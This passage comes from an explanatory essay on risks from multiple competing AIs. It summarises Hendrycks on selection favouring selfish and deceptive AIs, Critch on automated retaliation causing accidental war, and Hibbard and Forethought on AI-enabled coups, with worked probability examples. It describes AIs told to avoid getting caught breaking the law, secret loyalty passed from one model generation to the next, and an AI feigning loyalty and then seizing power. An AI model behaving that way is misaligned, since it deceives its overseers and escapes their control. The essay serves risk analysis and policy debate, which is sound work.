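Hendrycks expects selection to favour selfish AIs, meaning those that gain influence at people's expense, even without malice. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build cleverer AIs that are harder to understand, because people then have less control. In one of Hendrycks's examples, some companies tell their AIs never to break the law, while others tell them not to get caught. An AI with the looser rule has more options, so it will tend to make more money, and other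 companies will copy it.

A small disadvantage can matter a great deal if it lasts long enough. Suppose aligned AIs start with 90% of resources, but their resources grow 5% less in each generation than those of selfish AIs. After 43 generations they would have just under half of the total, and after 100 generations about 5%. Human generations take decades, but Hendrycks thinks several AI generations could eventually pass within minutes.

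The result depends on the size of the disadvantage. If the aligned AIs used only a billionth of their resources in each generation to look after people, they would keep their majority for about two billion generations. Critch accepts that supporting people would take very few resources in the long run, but he thinks ignoring human values could be a big advantage early on, when AIs are racing to expand.

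People also influence selection by deciding which AIs to buy. This could favour honest and helpful AIs, much as breeders have favoured friendly dogs. But it would also favour AIs that only seemed honest, and Hendrycks expects deception to spread. He recommends limits on what AIs may do and institutions that reward cooperation. A singleton could enforce such limits everywhere, while rivals would have to agree on them.

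### War by mistake

More rivals also mean more chances for an accident to start a war. In another of Critch's stories, two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons and retaliate automatically if it detects an attack. One system malfunctions, and the war that follows kills everyone. In an alternative version, people make the final decision, but this doesn't help because the faulty system misinforms them and they have orders to retaliate.

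If each country's system had a 1% chance a year of raising a false alarm that led to war, the chance of such a war within ten years would be 18% with two countries and 39% with five. Better detectors would reduce the risk, but Critch thinks the underlying problem is that each side relies on threats and has no way to calm a crisis. A slower war would give others time to make peace, but it could still kill everyone if both sides kept building robots to hunt each other's citizens.

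A singleton would end this danger once it was established, but trying to create one by force, or trying to prevent one, could start the same war.

### AI-enabled coups

The 10% thought experiment treats an aligned AI as one that serves humanity. In practice, an AI might faithfully serve whoever controls it. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, shows how little would have to change. Suppose an AI judges each outcome by adding up how much every person values it, with a weight c for each person's view:

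c₁·u₁ + c₂·u₂ + c₃·u₃ + …

If everyone has equal weight, the AI serves everyone equally. If each person's weight is proportional to their shares in a company, it serves the company's owners. If one person has a weight of 1 and everyone else has 0, it serves a dictator. Hibbard thinks a small group using AI to rule everyone else is a more likely threat than a war between AI and humanity.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025) examines how someone could use AI to seize power. Even dictators now need soldiers, officials and workers, but AI could replace these people with machines loyal to one person. A head of state might openly demand military robots that put his orders first, particularly during a crisis, when there is little time to argue about safeguards.

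The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company might order its AIs to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation could do the same to its successors. Years later, an army might buy robots designed by these AIs without knowing whom the robots would obey. Inspectors could find the hidden loyalty especially hard to detect if the company's AI was much better than their own.

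A small group with sole access to the most powerful AI might not need to control the army's robots at the start. It could use the AI to design new weapons in secret or to hack into the robots. According to Forethought, a coup in the country leading in AI might eventually give the plotters control of the world.

Better alignment doesn't remove the risk that an AI's controllers will use it to seize power, and may increase it. Suppose a single project has a 50% chance of building an AI that does what its controllers want, and there is a 40% chance that they would use such an AI to seize power. The chance of a good outcome, meaning an obedient AI and no coup, is 30%, and the chance of a coup is 20%. Raising the chance of an obedient AI to 90% would raise the chance of a good outcome to 54%, but also the chance of a coup to 36%. If the AI only pretended to be loyal, the plotters might seize power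 and then lose it to the AI.

Forethought considers the risk significantly higher if only one project is developing the most advanced AI, but still serious if several are. It advises governments not to merge all AI development into one project unless other dangers require it, and to buy military AI from several suppliers. If each supplier had an independent 5% chance of being compromised, an army that relied on one supplier would have a 5% chance of losing control of all its robots. If three suppliers each provided a third of the robots, the chance that most of the robots were compromised would be 0.7%.

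But the chance that at least one of the three was compromised would be 14%. Forethought notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Having several suppliers therefore protects a country only if the loyal robots would resist the disloyal ones.

Hibbard calls the choice between one AI and many "a real dilemma", because a single AI would tempt its owners with absolute power, while the behaviour of many would be very hard to predict. He suggests that AIs serving different groups might negotiate a common goal. This could give more people a say, but the deal could also leave some people out.

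### Millidge's paradox

Millidge's paradox is that defences against a misaligned leader, such as better computer security, also protect misaligned followers from an aligned leader. So whether these defences make people safer depends on how likely the leader is to be aligned.

Suppose people would have a 30% chance of being safe under rivalry between AIs, and strong defences would guarantee that rivalry by stopping any leader from becoming dominant. These defences would raise people's chance of safety from 10% to 30% if the leader had a 10% chance of being aligned, but lower it from 70% to 30% if the leader had a 70% chance. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that their advice depends on this comparison, and say that readers who think a single AI would be safer should reverse every recommendation.

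The air filters that Buterin recommends would protect people from a biological attack without stopping an aligned AI from shutting down a misaligned one. Defences that protect people's bodies, food and water are therefore easier to justify than those that protect every AI equally. But they wouldn't be enough against a robot army, and people would still have to decide how well to protect the AIs they hoped would defend them.

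Uncertainty about which AI to trust is also a reason to prevent any one of them from becoming dominant. Rivals could still agree to form a singleton later, but people might never be able to undo one that had locked in the wrong goals. Waiting is useful only if the rivals avoid a catastrophic war and the aligned ones don't lose too much ground in the meantime.

The same reasoning affects whether developers should race. Millidge argues that if a singleton would probably be bad, even a developer that can't win might help by staying close behind the leader, which would give the leader less time to achieve dominance. But racing also leaves less time for safety work. If racing reduced each AI's chance of being aligned from 10% to 5%, the chance that at least one of ten independent rivals was aligned would fall from 65% to 40%.
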